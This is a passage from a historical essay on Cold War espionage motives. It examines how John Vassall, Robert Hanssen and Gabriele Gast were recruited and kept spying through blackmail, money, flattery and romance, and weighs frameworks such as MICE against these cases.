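Vassall was a vicar's son who left school at 16 because his parents could no longer pay the fees. He trained as a photographer in the RAF, then joined the Admiralty in a junior grade. He arrived in Moscow in March 1954, aged 29. His first months there were "desperately lonely", according to his autobiography, the source for much of Mark Dunton's *The Scandalous Case of John Vassall* (2019). But the MI5 files show a social diary more like a top diplomat's than a clerk's, so he may well have been both busy and lonely. The historian Alex Grant suggests in *Sex, spies and scandal* (2024) that snubs from senior diplomats pushed him towards the company of Russian men.

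Sigmund Mikhailsky, a locally hired interpreter at the embassy, got theatre tickets and good food for the junior staff. He also worked for Soviet intelligence. He took Vassall to restaurants and introduced him to educated, charming Russians, and in 1954 one of them took him to dinner in a private room at the Hotel Berlin. After the meal Vassall could hardly stand. The men told him to undress, three of them joined him on a bed, and others took photographs. No one suggested to him until 1963 that the wine must have been drugged. Grant describes the evening as a gang rape and criticises the judge and the newspapers for overlooking this.

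The KGB waited some months before using the pictures. In March 1955 Vassall went to a flat with a Soviet military officer, and men in dark overcoats interrupted them in bed. They questioned him for several hours, showed him the photographs and told him he had committed a grave crime. They said that if he refused to cooperate, they would send the pictures to the embassy, the press and his family, and he might face trial and a Soviet prison. He refused to sign a confession but agreed to return the next evening.

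At first the KGB asked for very little. Its officers met Vassall every three weeks and wanted to know whom he liked and disliked at the embassy. They seemed sympathetic about homosexuality, and he began to confide in them. He later called their manner "paternal". That summer they started pressing him for papers, and after about eight months of persuasion he gave in. When they handed him a cigarette box containing a large sum in roubles just before Christmas, he was, he wrote, "afraid to refuse".

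Rebecca West (1964), in *The New Meaning of Treason*, did not believe the blackmail story and thought the KGB had probably staged the party so that Vassall could blame it if he was caught. She argued that embassy staff knew about such traps and often reported them, and that Vassall had spent years among gay men in London, who had to know how to deal with blackmailers. She says he was removing documents by the autumn of 1954, before the threats, but gives no evidence for that date. She wrote long before the MI5 files became public, and she plainly disliked him. Grant, who has used the files, accepts that the KGB blackmailed Vassall.

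### Why he went on in London

Vassall expected his troubles to end when his posting ended in 1956. But before he left, the KGB introduced him to "Gregory", an experienced officer with "an overpowering personality", who was to meet him in London that October. Vassall kept the appointment, although he was now out of reach of the Soviet police.

By then the KGB could reveal something worse about Vassall than the photographs. He had given secret papers to a hostile power and taken money for them, and each new delivery made it harder to confess. This may be why he kept spying, while most of the Soviet Jews whom the KGB pressed into spying in Israel gave up the task on arrival. They had presumably done little that the KGB could use against them.

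Gregory used reassurance as well as fear. He told Vassall that the information would help the cause of peace and that he was doing nothing wrong. This kind of treatment had a lasting effect. The National Archives' *Spies, Social Climbers, and Suspicious Stories* describes a 1971 prison interview with MI5 in which Vassall showed that he still greatly admired one of his former KGB controllers and cared a good deal about having been "understood" by him.

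The money also changed how Vassall lived. He earned about £700 a year and rented a flat in Dolphin Square, a fashionable block in Pimlico, for £500. He bought expensive clothes and took holidays in Capri and Egypt. Colleagues assumed he had private means. The Lord Chief Justice, Lord Parker, told him at his sentencing that one compelling reason for his spying was "pure, selfish greed". Lord Lexden, reviewing Grant's book, calls him an efficient, unemotional spy who was happy to have Soviet money. Vassall maintained that money gave only "a false feeling of security". Dunton thinks he used the luxuries to escape from the trouble he was in.

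If Vassall's account of the threats is even roughly true, he started spying because of them and not out of greed. Greed could still be why he did not look harder for a way out, since he could not have kept the flat on his salary.

The best evidence about his later motives comes from 1961 and 1962. Early in 1961 a court convicted five people of spying on the naval base at Portland, and a new handler, "Nikolai", told Vassall to stop until further notice. Vassall said this was a great relief. Shortly after Christmas Nikolai told him to start again. That spring Vassall asked Thomas Galbraith, a minister in whose private office he had worked, for advice, and Galbraith invited him to lunch. Before Galbraith came home, his wife happened to speak with disgust about the Portland spies. Vassall stopped talking, and by the time Galbraith arrived, Vassall was too disturbed to explain what he wanted.

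West, who tells this story, thinks Vassall may have hoped for a transfer to a job unconnected with defence, or even considered a full confession. Her account is somewhat more credible because she was so reluctant to see him as a victim. By 1962, at least, he seems to have wanted to stop, but the lunch does not prove that he had always been unwilling, since the long sentences given to the Portland spies would have frightened a paid source too.

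Although he wanted to leave, he then did some of his most damaging work. In August and early September, while acting as personal assistant to the head of his section, he took material far more important than what he normally handled.

### The case against coerced sources

The usual professional objection to coercion is that it produces resentful sources who do the minimum. Burkett adds that such a source can endanger the handler. The two often meet in a foreign country, where both may be breaking the law, and the source has many chances to double-cross or attack the handler.

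Vassall spied for about seven years and never turned on his handlers. He was productive, at least when he had good access. He had it for nearly a year in the Naval Intelligence Division, but then spent more than two years in Galbraith's office, where he saw little that interested the Soviets. From October 1959 he had good access again, in a branch that served the naval staff, where he dealt with papers on radar, torpedoes, gunnery trials and Allied tactics. A director of naval security who saw the photographs found in his flat judged that disclosing them would gravely endanger the state. The public record does not set out exactly what he gave the Soviets, so his value is hard to measure.

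One finding by the Radcliffe tribunal does fit the professional objection. The tribunal found that security in Vassall's last branch was so poor that "a more adventurous spy" could easily have obtained much more secret material. Vassall may have held back because he resented the work, or he may have been careful. Ana Montes, a willing source, also refused to look for secrets beyond her job.

Vassall's case disproves the strongest form of the objection to coercion, that a coerced source cannot last or produce anything valuable. It does not show that threats alone are enough, because the KGB added sympathy within weeks and money within a year. Nobody knows how long he would have worked for officers who only frightened him. The mixture seems the most likely explanation for his long service. Fear stopped him from leaving, while the pay and kindness gave him less reason to hate his handlers. It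 did not make him loyal, though. When he was caught, he told the police at once where to find his cameras and films, and talked until the early hours.

Pressure can also work without much friendship, as it does with police informants who cooperate to avoid jail. They face a penalty for a crime they have already committed, and cooperating reduces it. Vassall's cooperation increased the penalty he faced, because every document he handed over was another crime. Informants can also expect the arrangement to end when the case does, but the KGB gave Vassall no end date.

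The police also have practical advantages. They can check a tip by making a search or an arrest, and they can usually find an informant who breaks the agreement. Leniency still gives an informant a reason to lie, but the courts get some chance to expose the lie. An intelligence service that threatens to expose a source abroad is in a weaker position than it may appear. It needs him to believe the threat, but if it carries the threat out, it loses him and all his access.

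### A secret, a penalty and nobody to tell

Such a threat works only if the target has a secret, would be severely punished if it came out, and has nobody safe to tell. All three were true of Vassall. Sex between men was a crime in Britain, and the KGB had told him he could go to prison in the Soviet Union. He described the ambassador as "cold and aloof" and the very last person he could have approached. An old friend told Grant that Vassall lacked the nerve to go to senior diplomats because he did not belong to their social class. Grant thinks Vassall would have faced disgrace and prosecution whether he told the embassy or gave in.

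This answers much of West's argument that Vassall could easily have reported the blackmail. She mentions another clerk at the embassy, whom Mikhailsky drew into black-market deals and then began to blackmail. That clerk reported him, which ended Mikhailsky's time there. But admitting to illegal trading was much less dangerous than admitting to what the photographs showed. Dunton is less forgiving and points out that Vassall had charm and an active social life, but a man can have plenty of friends and still have no one he can trust with a secret that could send him to prison.

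The embassy also missed a chance to approach Vassall first. In 1955 a typist in the military attaché's office reported that Mikhailsky was under Russian control and named Vassall as one of four targets. Her chief wrote a note about it, but nobody raised the matter with Vassall, and Mikhailsky stayed for another nine months. According to an MI5 file quoted by The Independent, the "lamentable case of espionage might have been avoided". A private conversation could have helped, but only if Vassall had believed he could answer honestly.

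British personnel policy gave him little reason to believe it. A 1956 government statement listed homosexuality alongside drunkenness and drug addiction as a serious failing that departments had a duty to know about. After Vassall's conviction, the government tightened positive vetting, the background checks for people in sensitive posts, and extended it to more jobs. Officials were likely to reject a man for a post in communist Eastern Europe if they found out he was gay.

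This kept some vulnerable people away from the KGB, but it also gave gay staff a stronger reason to hide, and those who succeeded had more to lose if a foreign service found out. The checks were also not very good at finding them. Vassall passed his vetting in London after nearly a year in Naval Intelligence, although a referee had pointed out that he took little interest in women.

MI5's follow-up inquiries made it look even more dangerous to be honest. MI5 officer Charles Elwell interviewed Vassall dozens of times in prison and often brought him chocolates. Vassall thought he was helping to answer remaining questions. Grant reports that an RAF officer and an Australian diplomat had to resign because investigators suspected them of having slept with Vassall, although neither knew anything about his spying.

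Other reforms dealt with conditions at embassies. Hansard records Macmillan telling the House of Commons in May 1963 that even a trivial black-market purchase could leave a member of staff open to pressure. Embassies were to assume that local employees were normally agents or potential agents, and to report anything suspicious to the security service promptly. Tours of duty would stay fairly short. The junior staff of service attachés would come from the armed forces, which could more easily move them to less sensitive work afterwards. These precautions were sensible, but the reporting rule did little to help anyone who expected to lose his career if he reported.

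Parliament decriminalised sex between men in England and Wales in 1967. Officials considered the security implications but left their rules unchanged, so a gay official who disclosed his sexuality could still lose his clearance. In July 1991 the government announced that homosexuality was no longer a bar to full clearance, and in 2000 it ended the restrictions on gay people in the armed forces. Grant believes that someone in Vassall's position today could probably tell his superiors about the trap and keep his career. Some people would still fear their families' reaction.

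Petkus (2010) warned in *Ethics of Human Intelligence Operations* that "don't ask, don't tell", the American policy that required gay service members to conceal their sexuality, could cause problems unless they could disclose it confidentially. He also noted that homosexuality was still a crime in countries including Egypt and Lebanon, where the threat of exposure was still effective.

Intelligence services can also use secrets that have nothing to do with sex. Petkus describes how the Soviet secret police recruited informers by threatening to reveal their aristocratic ancestry or minor thefts, such as taking wood from a fence to burn during the siege of Leningrad. More recently, illegal dealing in vodka left a Russian diplomat open to recruitment by the FBI.

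## Robert Hanssen: ego, grievance and a handler he never met

Robert Hanssen of the FBI never met his handlers or told them his name, unlike John Vassall, who still admired one of his KGB controllers years after being arrested. Hanssen volunteered to spy for Soviet military intelligence, the GRU, in 1979, and sold secrets to Moscow in three periods before the FBI arrested him on 18 February 2001. He pleaded guilty that July, agreed to answer investigators' questions, and received a life sentence.

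*A Review of the FBI's Performance in Deterring, Detecting, and Investigating* (2003), by the Justice Department's Office of the Inspector General, is the main official account. The office's staff interviewed Hanssen at length, along with his relatives, friends and colleagues, but only a 31-page summary of the 674-page report is public. Many of the letters that Hanssen and the Russians exchanged also survive. Unlike prison interviews, his letters date from when he was still spying, though he was also trying to impress the people who paid him. In 2000 he told them that he had decided on this course at 14, after reading Kim Philby's book, but Philby's memoir came out in 1968, when Hanssen was in his twenties.

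### Three periods and a failed approach

Hanssen joined the FBI in 1976 and soon got the work he wanted, on a Soviet counterintelligence squad in New York. Eight months after that transfer, in November 1979, he delivered a package to a GRU officer with an offer to spy. Wilder writes that Hanssen had been reading the office's files on Russian spies, thought their methods amateurish, and was curious whether he could do better. His family was also short of money, and his wife Bonnie once broke into the children's piggy banks to last until payday.

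The GRU paid Hanssen at least $21,000, and he betrayed a long-standing FBI source inside the GRU. In the spring of 1981 Bonnie found him in the basement with a message from the Russians. Hanssen said he then confessed to a priest, broke off contact and gave money to charity.

In October 1985 he volunteered again, this time to the KGB, which he considered more professional and better paying. He wrote to Victor Cherkashin, the counterintelligence chief who was already dealing with Aldrich Ames, and named three KGB officers who had worked for the FBI. Ames had named the same men in June, so the KGB could check Hanssen's honesty. The Soviet authorities executed two of the men and imprisoned the third.

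Over the next six years Hanssen delivered thousands of pages, including American plans for nuclear war. He also warned the KGB that the FBI was investigating Felix Bloch, a senior State Department official, for espionage. The FBI never managed to build a case against Bloch.

Hanssen stopped spying in December 1991. He said he stopped out of guilt, but the Justice Department's Office of the Inspector General was sceptical. The Soviet Union was collapsing, and the FBI and CIA had started a new hunt for a traitor, so the risk of exposure had risen.

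His next move, in July 1993, was much less careful. The day after his father died, he walked up to a GRU officer in the garage of the officer's apartment building, said he was an FBI agent who had worked for the KGB, and held out a package. The officer refused it. The Russians apparently took the approach for an American provocation and protested to Washington. Hanssen followed the FBI's inquiry on the bureau's own computers.

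He went back to the Russians in 1999. That spring, while searching the FBI's case files, he had found the bureau's investigation of a Russian spy. The spy was Hanssen, but the investigators were pursuing an innocent CIA officer. Hanssen said he wanted to "save" the officer by warning Moscow, and that the case gave him the excitement he craved. His debts were also worse than ever, and he hoped to get about $100,000. The Russians paid him $50,000 and then repeatedly failed to collect what he left for them. In his last package he wrote that "something has aroused the sleeping tiger", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Spy Suspect May Have Revealed U.S. Bugging*.

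Hanssen hid his name from the Russians mainly to protect himself against "someone like me", meaning a Russian officer secretly working for the Americans. This sensible precaution worked for many years. But although the Russians did not know his name, they had kept records of the operation, a recording of a telephone call, and a plastic bag with his fingerprints on it. The FBI eventually obtained this material and used it to identify him.

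### What he asked for and what he got

Hanssen and the KGB exchanged packages at dead drops, hiding places where one side leaves something for the other to collect. Court papers published by CBS News list 33 packages the Russians left for him, 22 he left for them, and 27 letters from him.

In his first letter to Cherkashin, Hanssen asked for $100,000, and the KGB left him $50,000. In his reply, he said he had little use for more than $100,000 because he could not spend or invest it without attracting attention. He asked instead for diamonds as security for his children, and eventually an escape plan. He also hoped the KGB would take him on as a guest lecturer later in life. The KGB bought him three diamonds worth about $54,000 in all, and he later returned two for cash.

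Hanssen received about $600,000 in cash and diamonds in total. The Los Angeles Times' *Diamonds Are a Spy’s Best Friend* gives his FBI salary as $114,000, so spying brought him a little over five years' pay. The Russians told him that another $800,000 was waiting in Moscow. He didn't believe them, but he kept spying. He wrote that such money was not really put away "except in some vague accounting sense", and that the FBI did the same with its own sources.

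The Justice Department Office of the Inspector General reasonably concluded that greed does not fully explain Hanssen's spying, but money probably mattered more than he admitted. He was short of it when he started in 1979 and again in 1999. He denied needing money in 1993, yet he asked his mother for $10,000 on the day he approached the GRU officer. He spent the KGB's cash on an extension to his house, private schools, strip clubs, and a Mercedes for a stripper he had befriended.

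The KGB also praised Hanssen a great deal in its letters. His "friends", as they signed themselves, passed on the thanks of the KGB's chairman, congratulated him on a promotion, and told him some of his material had gone "to the very top". They admired his "sharp-as-a-razor mind". One letter included lines of poetry about having no time to stop and stare. Hanssen told them an earlier thank-you was "deeply appreciated" and called a payment of $40,000 "too generous".

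Hanssen often lectured his handlers. He rejected their hiding places and plans for meetings, suggested that the Soviet Union study how Mayor Richard J. Daley had run Chicago, and told them never to patronise him. But when they failed to answer in 2000, he wrote "I hate silence" and begged them to at least say goodbye.

### Three motives filed under ego

"Ego" covers several things in this correspondence, one of which is the wish for recognition. Hanssen could not boast to his colleagues, so only the Russians could give him recognition for his best work. This explains why he was grateful for ordinary compliments and distressed when the letters stopped. The wish for recognition also fits his childhood, since his father, a Chicago police lieutenant, emotionally abused him. It would also fit the sense of failure that David Charney, who interviewed Hanssen in prison, considers central to espionage.

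A person with a grievance wants to get even with an employer, whether or not anyone praises them for it. Jeffrey Carney, an American air force linguist in West Berlin who spied for East Germany, is a much clearer example than Hanssen. The air force had withdrawn his qualification as a language instructor, and he blamed his supervisors' ill will. Wilder quotes him as saying that each time he took information out he felt he was "slapping my supervisors in the face".

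The dates of Hanssen's spying count against Wilder's view that he was driven by a similar strand of resentment. He began spying soon after the FBI gave him the posting he had sought, and his career was going normally during his most active years. His real setback came in 1994, when the bureau removed him as chief of a headquarters unit, and he did not return to the Russians for another five years. He did believe that grievance could motivate other people. In 1991 he suggested that the KGB try to recruit his best friend, a military officer who had just learned that he would not be promoted.

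Hanssen also seems to have enjoyed feeling secretly superior. Wilder describes "duping delight", the sense of power some people get from deceiving others, which can be strong enough to override their judgment. It depends on the victims not knowing, so anonymity doesn't reduce it. During his first period of spying, Hanssen set up an FBI camera at a site he was using for exchanges with the GRU. Later he broke into colleagues' computers, read secret files, and reported the break-in to his managers as a demonstration of a security flaw. When the FBI arrested him, he asked what had taken them so long. He had kept a secret from the Russians too, since the KGB didn't know his name.

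A source who wants recognition needs regular attention from a handler and may panic without it, while one with a grievance mostly needs a way to hurt their employer. A source who enjoys fooling people needs very little from a handler but may take foolish risks for fun, as Hanssen did. His letters and behaviour suggest that he was motivated much more by a desire for recognition and a secret sense of superiority than by grievance.

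Unlike Hanssen, who received compliments only in writing, Stig Wennerström, a Swedish air force colonel who spied for the GRU until his arrest in 1963, received recognition in person. Camp (2019), in *Lessons Learned from Historical Counterintelligence Case Studies*, also treats ego as a motive in Wennerström's case. As an air attaché in Moscow and Washington, he could meet Soviet officers socially without raising suspicion, and by his own account he came to value the friendship and respect of the general who handled him.

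### Personality, crisis and opportunity

Wilder attributes espionage to a combination of three conditions rather than a single motive. A person must have a vulnerable personality, an acute personal crisis and an easy opportunity. Her account covers people who spy for selfish reasons and excludes those who do it at great sacrifice because they think it is right.

The vulnerable personalities she describes are mostly psychopathic, narcissistic or immature. Psychopaths feel little remorse and enjoy risk and manipulation. Narcissists have an inflated but fragile opinion of themselves and need others to confirm it. Immature people act on fantasies without thinking about the consequences. William Kampiles, a junior CIA officer whom the agency had rejected for training as a case officer, sold the Soviets a satellite manual for $3,000 in 1978. He imagined that this would let him pose as a double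 agent and persuade the CIA to take him back. The psychologists who assessed Hanssen found a mixture of psychopathic, narcissistic and dependent features.

The crisis may be public, such as a divorce or bankruptcy, or it may be a private humiliation. It narrows a person's attention to the immediate problem, so that spying looks like a way out. The opportunity includes both access to secrets and a buyer, and professional handlers work hard to seem safe and generous. Each condition can make the others worse. Difficult people have more crises, which further weaken their judgment. Some intelligence services also create a crisis, such as by increasing a target's debts.

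Carney's case shows all three at once. One night in 1983, after a bitter family visit and the trouble at work, he was drinking alone in West Berlin and thinking about suicide. He read about a Taiwanese pilot whom China had welcomed as a hero for defecting, then took a taxi to Checkpoint Charlie and walked across to defect. The East Germans talked him into going back to his base as a spy.

Wilder's theory fits Hanssen less neatly. His personality was plainly vulnerable, and he had an extraordinary opportunity. In 25 years the FBI never gave him a lie-detector test or asked him to fill in a financial disclosure form, and it reinvestigated his background only once. But it is hard to find an acute crisis in October 1985. The Justice Department Office of the Inspector General attributes his return to spying mainly to his fascination with espionage, his wish for recognition, and the fact that he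 had already got away with it. Wilder allows for crises that nobody else can see, so this part of her theory is difficult to disprove.

*Why Spy Now?* (Wilder, 2017) extends the account to leakers, who make classified information public without permission, usually through journalists or the internet. They are rarely paid and have no handler in the usual sense. Wilder thinks the internet has changed opportunity most, because people no longer need to find an embassy officer to pass on secrets. Anonymous admirers online can also encourage a person's inflated view of themselves, although she accepts that some online contacts calm troubled people. Part of her evidence comes from Canadian surveys in which people who named trolling as their favourite online activity scored highest for traits including narcissism and sadism, but findings about trolls are weak evidence about leakers.

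Wilder's case studies can show how the three conditions came together in a particular life, but not how often the same conditions lead to nothing. She acknowledges this, and warns that hindsight makes warning signs look more obvious than they were. American authorities arrested 20 people for espionage in 1984 and 1985, when arrests were unusually high, while more than 1.2 million top-secret clearances were active in 2015. Suppose a psychological test identified all of 20 spies in a workforce of that size and wrongly flagged only 1% of everyone else. It would still flag about 12,000 innocent people, roughly 600 for every spy. The studies also lack a matched group of people who had similar personalities, debts and access but stayed honest. For these reasons, her account is more useful for deciding which employees to help than which to accuse.

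### Knowing the state but not the handler

Wilder notes that intelligence officers rarely run an anonymous source for long because they worry about security and whether the information is true. Hanssen addressed the second concern by sending original documents and names that the KGB could check. Despite his anonymity, he spied for about nine years in all.

Doing everything in writing caused problems. In 1986 the KGB left his money under the wrong corner of a footbridge. In 1987 he failed to find a package in the dark, and complained that he could not wade through mud in a business suit. The KGB could not read his first computer disks. It also had little power over him, since it could not visit him, threaten him or insist on a meeting.

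The letters were enough to hold Hanssen's loyalty, or at least his interest, partly because he knew which state they came from. He had studied the KGB for years and chose, by name, whom to write to at the Soviet embassy. The Russians mentioned details from old messages to prove that nobody had taken over the correspondence, and he thanked them for it. He could not have told from a typed letter who or what had written it, but he had excellent reasons to think it came from Moscow.

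A source can also hold such a belief despite evidence against it. Earl Pitts, another FBI agent, began spying for the Soviets in 1987. The FBI later sent him false Russian contacts, and he apparently never realised who they were, according to The Moscow Times' *Affidavit FBI Agent Motivated by Greed*. He kept in touch with his "Russian" handlers even after finding a surveillance device in his office in November 1995.

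## Gabriele Gast: recruitment through love

Gabriele Gast, a West German student, agreed to help East German intelligence so that she could keep seeing a man she had met on a research trip. She later became a senior analyst in the BND, West Germany's foreign intelligence service, and copied its secrets for the East Germans for almost 17 years before her arrest in September 1990. A Bavarian court sentenced her to six years and nine months in prison.

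Gast worked for the HVA, the foreign intelligence branch of the Stasi. The HVA destroyed most of its archive as East Germany collapsed, so little survives to show what its officers thought of her at the time. Historians have a database listing what she delivered, evidence from her trial, the recollections of former officers, and her own testimony and memoir. Before publishing the memoir in 1999, she talked to several of the men involved in her case, which may have made it more accurate but less independent.

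### An outing to Dresden

In the summer of 1968 Gast was 25 and writing a doctoral thesis on the political role of women in East Germany. She came from a conservative Catholic family and belonged to the CDU, West Germany's main centre-right party. Her cousins in the East German town of Plauen arranged permission for a visit, and the local Stasi prepared for it. In Karl-Marx-Stadt, now Chemnitz, her official escort introduced her to a charming car mechanic eight years her senior. He called himself Karl-Heinz Schmidt, but his real name was Karl-Heinz Schneider and he worked for the Stasi. She joined the two men on a trip to Dresden and bought Schneider a glass of wine that evening.

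Gast came back a few months later, and the couple began meeting in East Berlin, which she could visit on a day pass. She needed an excuse for so many trips, and Schneider said a friend could help. The friend, who also used a false name, told her both men worked for the Stasi. He said their superiors suspected her of spying on Schneider for West German intelligence, and that she could calm them by showing some willingness to help. Gast took this to mean that she could go on seeing Schneider if she helped.

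The Stasi asked for very little at first, as the Cubans had with Ana Montes. The friend wanted the names of a few students and some gossip about professors, and Gast had no secrets to betray. She knew which state she was helping, but not either man's real name or whether Schneider's feelings were genuine. The offer contained a threat, but only of losing the relationship, which was much milder than the photographs the KGB used against John Vassall.

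The HVA trained her and gave her the code name "Gisela". On Tuesday evenings she took down strings of numbers from a shortwave broadcast, and some of the messages she decoded were love notes from Schneider. She and Schneider became engaged in 1970 and celebrated at a Stasi guest house. Their parents did not know. The friend from East Berlin was the only guest, and the head of his department sent good wishes on tape.

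### New reasons to continue

Gast joined the BND in November 1973. By 1986 she was deputy head of its Soviet section and was preparing reports for the chancellor's office and the foreign and defence ministries. The HVA let her choose what to copy. *Women Agents in the East German State Security* (Müller-Enbergs and Friis, 2021) attributes 7,816 entries in the HVA's database to her case, and the database covers only part of her time at the BND. For comparison, Johanna Olbrich, an East German who worked under a false identity as a secretary to West German liberal politicians, had 492 entries and was the most successful source of her HVA subdepartment. The two women had very different access, and the number of entries does not measure their value, but Gast was clearly productive. The KGB probably also benefited from her work. According to Maddrell, in *Cooperation between the HVA and the KGB,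 1951-89*, the HVA gave the KGB almost all its important information and withheld only the names of its sources.

The affair gradually cooled, although Gast and Schneider still spent weekends together in Austria and northern Italy. By then she had other reasons to go on, including the personal attention of Markus Wolf, the head of the HVA. The quality of her reports had made him curious, and in 1975 he joined the couple at a rented bungalow on the Yugoslav coast. He and Gast met seven times over the years, cooking for themselves and talking frankly about politics. He took her opinions seriously and impressed her by admitting how far the communist countries still had to go. Wolf liked to call his sources "scouts for peace" and gave her a reason to be proud of the work by encouraging her to believe that her reports helped relations between East and West.

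Her politics also changed. She opposed the Soviet invasion of Czechoslovakia in 1968, but in 1980 she applied to join East Germany's ruling party, which took six years to process her application. She never accepted payment. There is little sign that she became a convinced Marxist, and keeping the peace seems to have mattered more to her than communist doctrine.

In the same year she tried to step back. She had concluded that she would never marry or have children of her own, and she decided to take in her sister's adopted son, a disabled five-year-old. An arrest would now harm the boy, and she could no longer escape to East Germany because she would not leave him behind. In January 1980 she told Schneider that she wanted to do less for the HVA. Its leadership answered that if she withdrew, her regular meetings with Schneider would end, so she carried on. She tried several more times during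 the 1980s to reduce her spying or stop, and each time the HVA persuaded her to continue.

Müller-Enbergs and Friis give a political reason for her decision to continue. NATO had recently announced that it would station new nuclear missiles in Western Europe while offering Moscow talks on limiting them, and Gast believed that world peace was at stake. She could have feared both a war and losing Schneider, but the two explanations give very different impressions of how much he still mattered to her 12 years after they met.

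### Motive or introduction?

Müller-Enbergs and Friis think that love's main role was to bring Gast into contact with the HVA, and that her independent political views lasted better than the romance. The best evidence for this is that after prison, when she knew Schneider had courted her on orders, she still defended her work for East Germany and remained a communist. The CIA's *Romeo Spies*, a popular account that describes her case without naming her, offers another explanation, that she was in love with the excitement of espionage, but gives no evidence for it.

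However, political agreement cannot explain why she started, since she was then a member of a conservative party. The threat to stop her meetings with Schneider also worked in 1980, when her politics had already changed a great deal. In September 1990, shortly before East Germany ceased to exist, she was arrested at the border while driving to Austria to see him one last time. After her interrogators told her Schneider's real name, she wrote Wolf a long letter begging him to say that the affair had been more than a professional deception. Wolf did not reply. The trip and the letter make it hard to believe that love had only been a way to introduce her to spying.

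Gast's own explanations are hard to rely on because different audiences favoured different motives. A defendant who had spied for love could hope for some sympathy in court. In 1996 a German court gave a suspended sentence to a woman who had passed on thousands of documents from the American embassy, and the judge blamed her "blind adoration" of the man who recruited her. Gast later joined a group of former East German sources campaigning for rehabilitation, and spies who had acted from conviction were more useful to that campaign.

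The CIA account suggests a possible test of whether a woman spied for love. When a man had to disappear, the HVA sometimes sent a replacement. Women who had spied for love of the first man typically refused the second and stopped work, while those who enjoyed the spying often accepted him. Gast never faced this choice, because Schneider stayed in contact with her to the end. She did lose Wolf, who retired in 1986. Eichner (2015), in *Agentin in der BND-Zentrale*, quotes Wolf's successor, Werner Großmann, who asked to meet her and was turned down. Großmann thought that any newcomer would have disturbed her close relationships with Wolf and her handlers, and he said that her work never suffered. Klaus Eichner is a former HVA officer, and both men had reason to remember the operation fondly. If they are right, Gast could by then work without the chief's attention, though she still had Schneider.

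Love therefore seems to explain why Gast began and part of why she found it so hard to stop. It probably would not have kept her working for so long without her politics and pride. In a 1987 training manual on West German secretaries, the HVA called close friendships and love affairs a proven basis for cooperation, but warned that other motives, such as sympathy for East Germany, should "stabilise" them.

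MICE has no category for affection. An analyst could classify Gast under ideology because of her later beliefs, coercion because of the threat in 1980, or ego because of Wolf's attention, but none of these would account for her relationship with Schneider. Even PERSEREC's "ingratiation", the closest category in the later lists, doesn't quite describe someone who wants to keep a relationship rather than win approval.

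### How common was it?

Stories about "Romeo" spies have made the method look more common than it was. Women made up 28% of the HVA's 1,553 sources in West Germany in 1988, according to Müller-Enbergs and Friis, and most had nothing to do with a planned seduction. They cite a study by the historian Georg Herbstritt of 499 people whom German prosecutors investigated after reunification. About 22% were women, and Herbstritt could classify only seven cases as "Romeos", equal to roughly 6% of the women. Only 47 of the 466 women in the HVA's 1988 records were secretaries, the usual targets in the stories, while 141 were students, as Gast had been when she was recruited.

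Seven is probably too low a figure for the whole Cold War. The investigations concentrated on people who were still spying in the late 1980s, because it was too late to prosecute many earlier cases. West German counterintelligence exposed 58 secretaries between 1949 and 1987, though that number includes women who spied for other reasons. Some of the evidence is also hard to find in the HVA's records. The HVA had a category called "personal affection", but it registered the seven women under ideology or as "false flag" cases, in which a source believes she is working for someone else. Even so, the true number would have to be many times higher for seduction to count as a typical method.

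Recruitment through love may have been rare partly because it took so much time. After approaching a woman in the West, the HVA could take two or three years, or longer, before it was ready to recruit her. Schneider was still meeting Gast 22 years after their trip to Dresden. According to the CIA account, screening eliminated 99% of the men considered for this work. The NZ Herald reported that the HVA often cared less about their looks than about their affability and emotional intelligence. The men it chose then needed training and a false identity that would hold up through years of intimacy.

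The HVA forbade its men to marry their sources because West German authorities investigated anyone who wanted to marry a state employee with access to secrets. One source, a Catholic interpreter at NATO's headquarters in Paris, believed her lover was a Danish intelligence officer. She felt guilty about the affair and the spying, and wanted to confess and get married. The East Germans sent a man disguised as a Danish-speaking priest, who heard her confession and encouraged her to continue.

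Wolf thought the results justified the effort, because one woman with the right access and motivation could provide more intelligence than ten male diplomats. The results certainly justified it in Gast's case, but she was one of the HVA's great successes. Many other women ended the relationship when the man asked them to spy, and nobody has added up the years the HVA spent on them.

### The women's complaint

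The HVA staged a wedding for a secretary it code-named "Inge". She had met her lover on the Black Sea coast in Bulgaria, where he lied to her about who he was. When a newspaper revealed that he was an East German spy, he admitted it, and she stayed with him. The HVA paid for her to learn French and shorthand, and she found a job in the West German chancellery, where she copied documents for several years. She wanted to marry him, so the East Germans arranged a ceremony with vows, rings and a register to sign. Inge learned the wedding was a hoax only when she was arrested in 1977. She received a sentence of four years and three months.

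Because the arrest and the discovery happened at the same time, it is impossible to say whether the truth alone would have ended her spying. She had already forgiven him for lying about his job, but a false marriage was a much more serious deception. Müller-Enbergs and Friis point out that women like her lost their jobs and the relationship as well as their freedom when they were exposed. They dislike the word "Romeo" because it makes planned manipulation sound romantic.

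The woman from the American embassy used her trial to find out whether her lover, who had since died, had really loved her. Gast had asked Wolf much the same question in her letter. Both women had risked prison partly for a relationship whose real purpose the other side had hidden from them. Some of the men fell in love, and several couples later married, but the women could not reliably tell at the time whether a man's love was real. Wolf wrote in his autobiography that he had been running "an intelligence service, not a lonely-hearts club", after conceding that the ends had not always justified the means.

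In public, Gast complained more about being abandoned than about being seduced. In a speech in March 1995, which Eichner reprints in full, she mocked the label "Romeo victim" and defended her work for East Germany. She said that since the country's collapse, others had treated its western sources as objects. By her account, turncoats had traded them to win favour with the new authorities, newspapers had used them for lurid headlines, and prosecutors had pursued them without mercy. She asked where the East German officials, including her own former chiefs, had been when the sources went to prison.

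Gast also told her audience that at the BND she had helped recruit foreigners as spies, using methods that ranged from gentle persuasion to extortion, and that no German court had punished her for it. She meant to show that the courts had a double standard. Some of the people she helped recruit could have complained, as she did, of being used.

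## Pyotr Popov: the handler's influence and the RASCLS framework

Markus Wolf's personal attention helped keep Gabriele Gast spying for East Germany. Pyotr Popov, an officer of the GRU, Soviet military intelligence, became similarly attached to his CIA handlers in the 1950s, especially George Kisevalter. Burkett uses Popov's case to argue that the handler's influence explains much about a source that MICE does not.

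John Hart's *Pyotr Semyonovich Popov* (1997) presents Popov as the first Russian after the Second World War to give the CIA information of significant interest. Much of the story comes from the agency and its retired officers. One important source, the CIA's internal study *Popov: The Conformist Who Failed* (2022), which the agency has released in part, quotes what Popov told his handlers at the time. That is better evidence than a prisoner's recollection, but the study is also the CIA's account of one of its own successes.

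### A volunteer in Vienna

In Vienna on 1 January 1953, a short, neatly dressed man approached an American vice consul who was getting into his car, asked him for directions, handed him a letter and walked away. The writer called himself a Soviet officer and offered "certain services". He named a street where an American officer could meet him at six that evening or on the following Saturdays.

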